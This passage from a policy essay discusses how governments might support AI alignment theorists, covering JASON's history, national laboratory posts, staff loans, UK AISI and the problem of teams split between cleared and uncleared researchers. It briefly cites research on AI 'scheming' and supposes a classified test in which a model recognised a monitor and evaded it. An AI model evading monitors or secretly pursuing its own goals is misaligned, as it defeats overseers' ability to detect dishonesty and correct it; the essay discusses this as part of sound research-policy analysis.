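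JASON has twice faced closure. In 2002 it refused to let DARPA choose new members, and a change in its administration settled the dispute (Physics World). In 2019 the Pentagon decided to end its long-standing contract with the group (Defense News, *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*, 2019). The Federation of American Scientists reported that even insiders found the Pentagon's reasons obscure. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, took over the contract and later planned to extend the work for another year (Defense Daily, *NNSA to Contract for More JASON Work by April*). The members kept their professorships throughout, which is a big advantage over full-time government employment.

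### Laboratory posts and university loans

Some American national laboratories, including Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, do no classified research. Lawrence Berkeley is in the same city as Resolution's main office, so a government could fund posts there for theorists who refuse to leave the San Francisco Bay Area.

Even the weapons laboratories have a good record of doing theoretical work openly. Mitchell Feigenbaum discovered at Los Alamos in the 1970s that very different systems become chaotic in the same mathematical pattern, and Paul Ginsparg started what became arXiv there in 1991. But since 2025, US law has barred most citizens of China, Russia and a few other countries from the non-public parts of these laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. None of the national laboratories seems to have a substantial group working on alignment theory.

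Staff loans are useful for research only if the host leaves the academic time for it. At the National Science Foundation, academics on loan mostly manage grant programmes and can spend up to 50 days a year on their own research. UKRI (2026), Britain's public research funder, advertised a more suitable cybersecurity fellowship, in which the fellow and the government host choose the research questions together. A theorist would need a similar say, because officials will usually have questions that seem more urgent than whether a proof about debate can use weaker assumptions.

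UK AISI has already shared senior researchers with universities. Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield became research directors at the institute while keeping their posts as Oxford professors. In 2025 Summerfield and colleagues at the institute published a paper criticising research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. They compared this research with studies from the 1970s that claimed apes had learned human language, and argued that both relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory. Government researchers can therefore take part in conceptual arguments, and even publicly criticise a popular line of work.

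British intelligence agencies also fund fellowships for postdoctoral researchers who stay at universities. The scheme only occasionally requires vetting, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Eligibility criteria*, but it restricts nationality, and fellows who need vetting and fail it lose the award. A theorist with close relatives abroad might prefer to find out whether vetting is needed before starting a two-year project.

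### What theorists lose by staying outside

How much a theorist loses by working outside government depends on the problem. A theorist can do most of the work of improving a debate protocol with public papers and a commercial AI model, but checking whether the newest models satisfy the assumptions of a proof requires access to those models, preferably before their release. UK AISI gets such access to several companies' models. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing.

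Leaving government may not remove the need for secrecy. Resolution's founders expected companies to keep their strongest models from groups with weak security, and warned that a company might not be free to decide alone who gets access.

Events in late 2026 support the warning about access more than the expectation about security. The cryptography rules that the NSA was considering would limit what companies could let customers do with their models. The companies' own restrictions mostly covered dangerous subjects. In November, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and let organisations in those fields apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. Neither these safeguards nor Anthropic's December ban on code-breaking required alignment theorists to work in a secure building. Resolution's expectation about security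 could still prove right for models that companies have not released at all.

Large organisations can afford security more easily. If a secure facility costs $2 million a year, that is $200,000 per person for a team of ten, but about $33,000 for a team of 60. The facility might also restrict contact with other groups. Resolution wants to share its research software with sister organisations, but its founders don't yet know how this would fit with the security that companies may demand. A non-profit could end up with some of the isolation that made its staff leave government or decide not to join it.

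Outsiders also lack access to intelligence about threats. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes partnerships with the National Cyber Security Centre, the military's research laboratory and the wider national security community that help the institute understand existing threats. Such intelligence would matter to a theorist who studies whether attackers can defeat a monitor, because a proof may assume that attackers are weaker than they are. It would matter much less to someone trying to define what an agent is.

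Access to government decisions is harder to replace. UK AISI briefs British and American officials directly on its findings, while most outsiders have to publish and hope that someone in government reads the paper. Alignment Project applicants get some help from a research sponsor at UK AISI. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant spends about four weeks improving the proposal with the sponsor. Successful applicants may continue to have monthly talks with their sponsor, who can pass useful results to officials.

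### Teams with open and cleared members

A government could try to combine public discussion with access to secret models by dividing a team. Most theorists would work in public without clearances, and a few cleared colleagues would test the theorists' ideas on the models.

Suppose Anna, who has no clearance, is trying to prove that a monitor will catch a dishonest model. Ben, her cleared colleague, has seen a classified test in which a model recognised this kind of monitor and evaded it. He knows that one of her assumptions is false but can't tell her. If he advises her to try something else, she can't judge whether he is right, and he may already have revealed too much. She could spend a year on the proof, publish it and persuade other people to build on it.

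Even Ben's silence can reveal information. Suppose one in ten of Anna's drafts touches on a secret problem, and Ben comments on none of those but on 90% of the others. If he says nothing about a draft, there is a 53% chance that it touches on a secret (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1)). Commenting on only half of the ordinary drafts would reduce this to 18%, but Anna would lose 36 harmless and possibly useful sets of comments for every 100 drafts. It may be simpler for Ben to avoid the whole subject, in public as well as with Anna.

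JASON members faced a version of this problem in astronomy. In 1982 one of them, William Happer, proposed using a laser to create an artificial star by making sodium atoms glow about 90 kilometres up. A telescope could use this star to measure how the atmosphere was blurring its view and correct the image. The military kept the idea secret. Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, published the idea of laser guide stars in 1985, but scientists who knew about the military's successful tests could not tell them that the method worked. The government declassified the research in 1991, after Claire Max, an astrophysicist in JASON, and others pressed for its release.

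GCHQ handled a similar problem better. In 2014 its researchers revealed that they had secretly designed an encryption method to resist quantum computers, then abandoned it after finding a way for a quantum computer to break it. Academics needed the warning because they had meanwhile proposed systems that relied on a closely related mathematical problem. GCHQ's paper only sketched the attack, and academics worked out the missing parts over the next two years. They could do this because the paper gave them reasons to examine, which Ben cannot give Anna.

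The sponsors of Alignment Project grants could be in Ben's position, since some UK AISI staff see unreleased models and sensitive test results. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The institute could reduce the risk by choosing sponsors who have not seen secret results on the same subject, although a small team may have no one else with the right expertise.

A divided team would also need a quick way to release negative results. For example, an official could agree to decide within two weeks whether Ben may tell Anna, without describing the test, that her assumption is false. Ben might be allowed to ask her an ordinary technical question, such as whether her proof still works if the model can recognise the monitor. But under the Heilbronn Institute's rules, even that question could need GCHQ's permission if it came from the secret half of his work.
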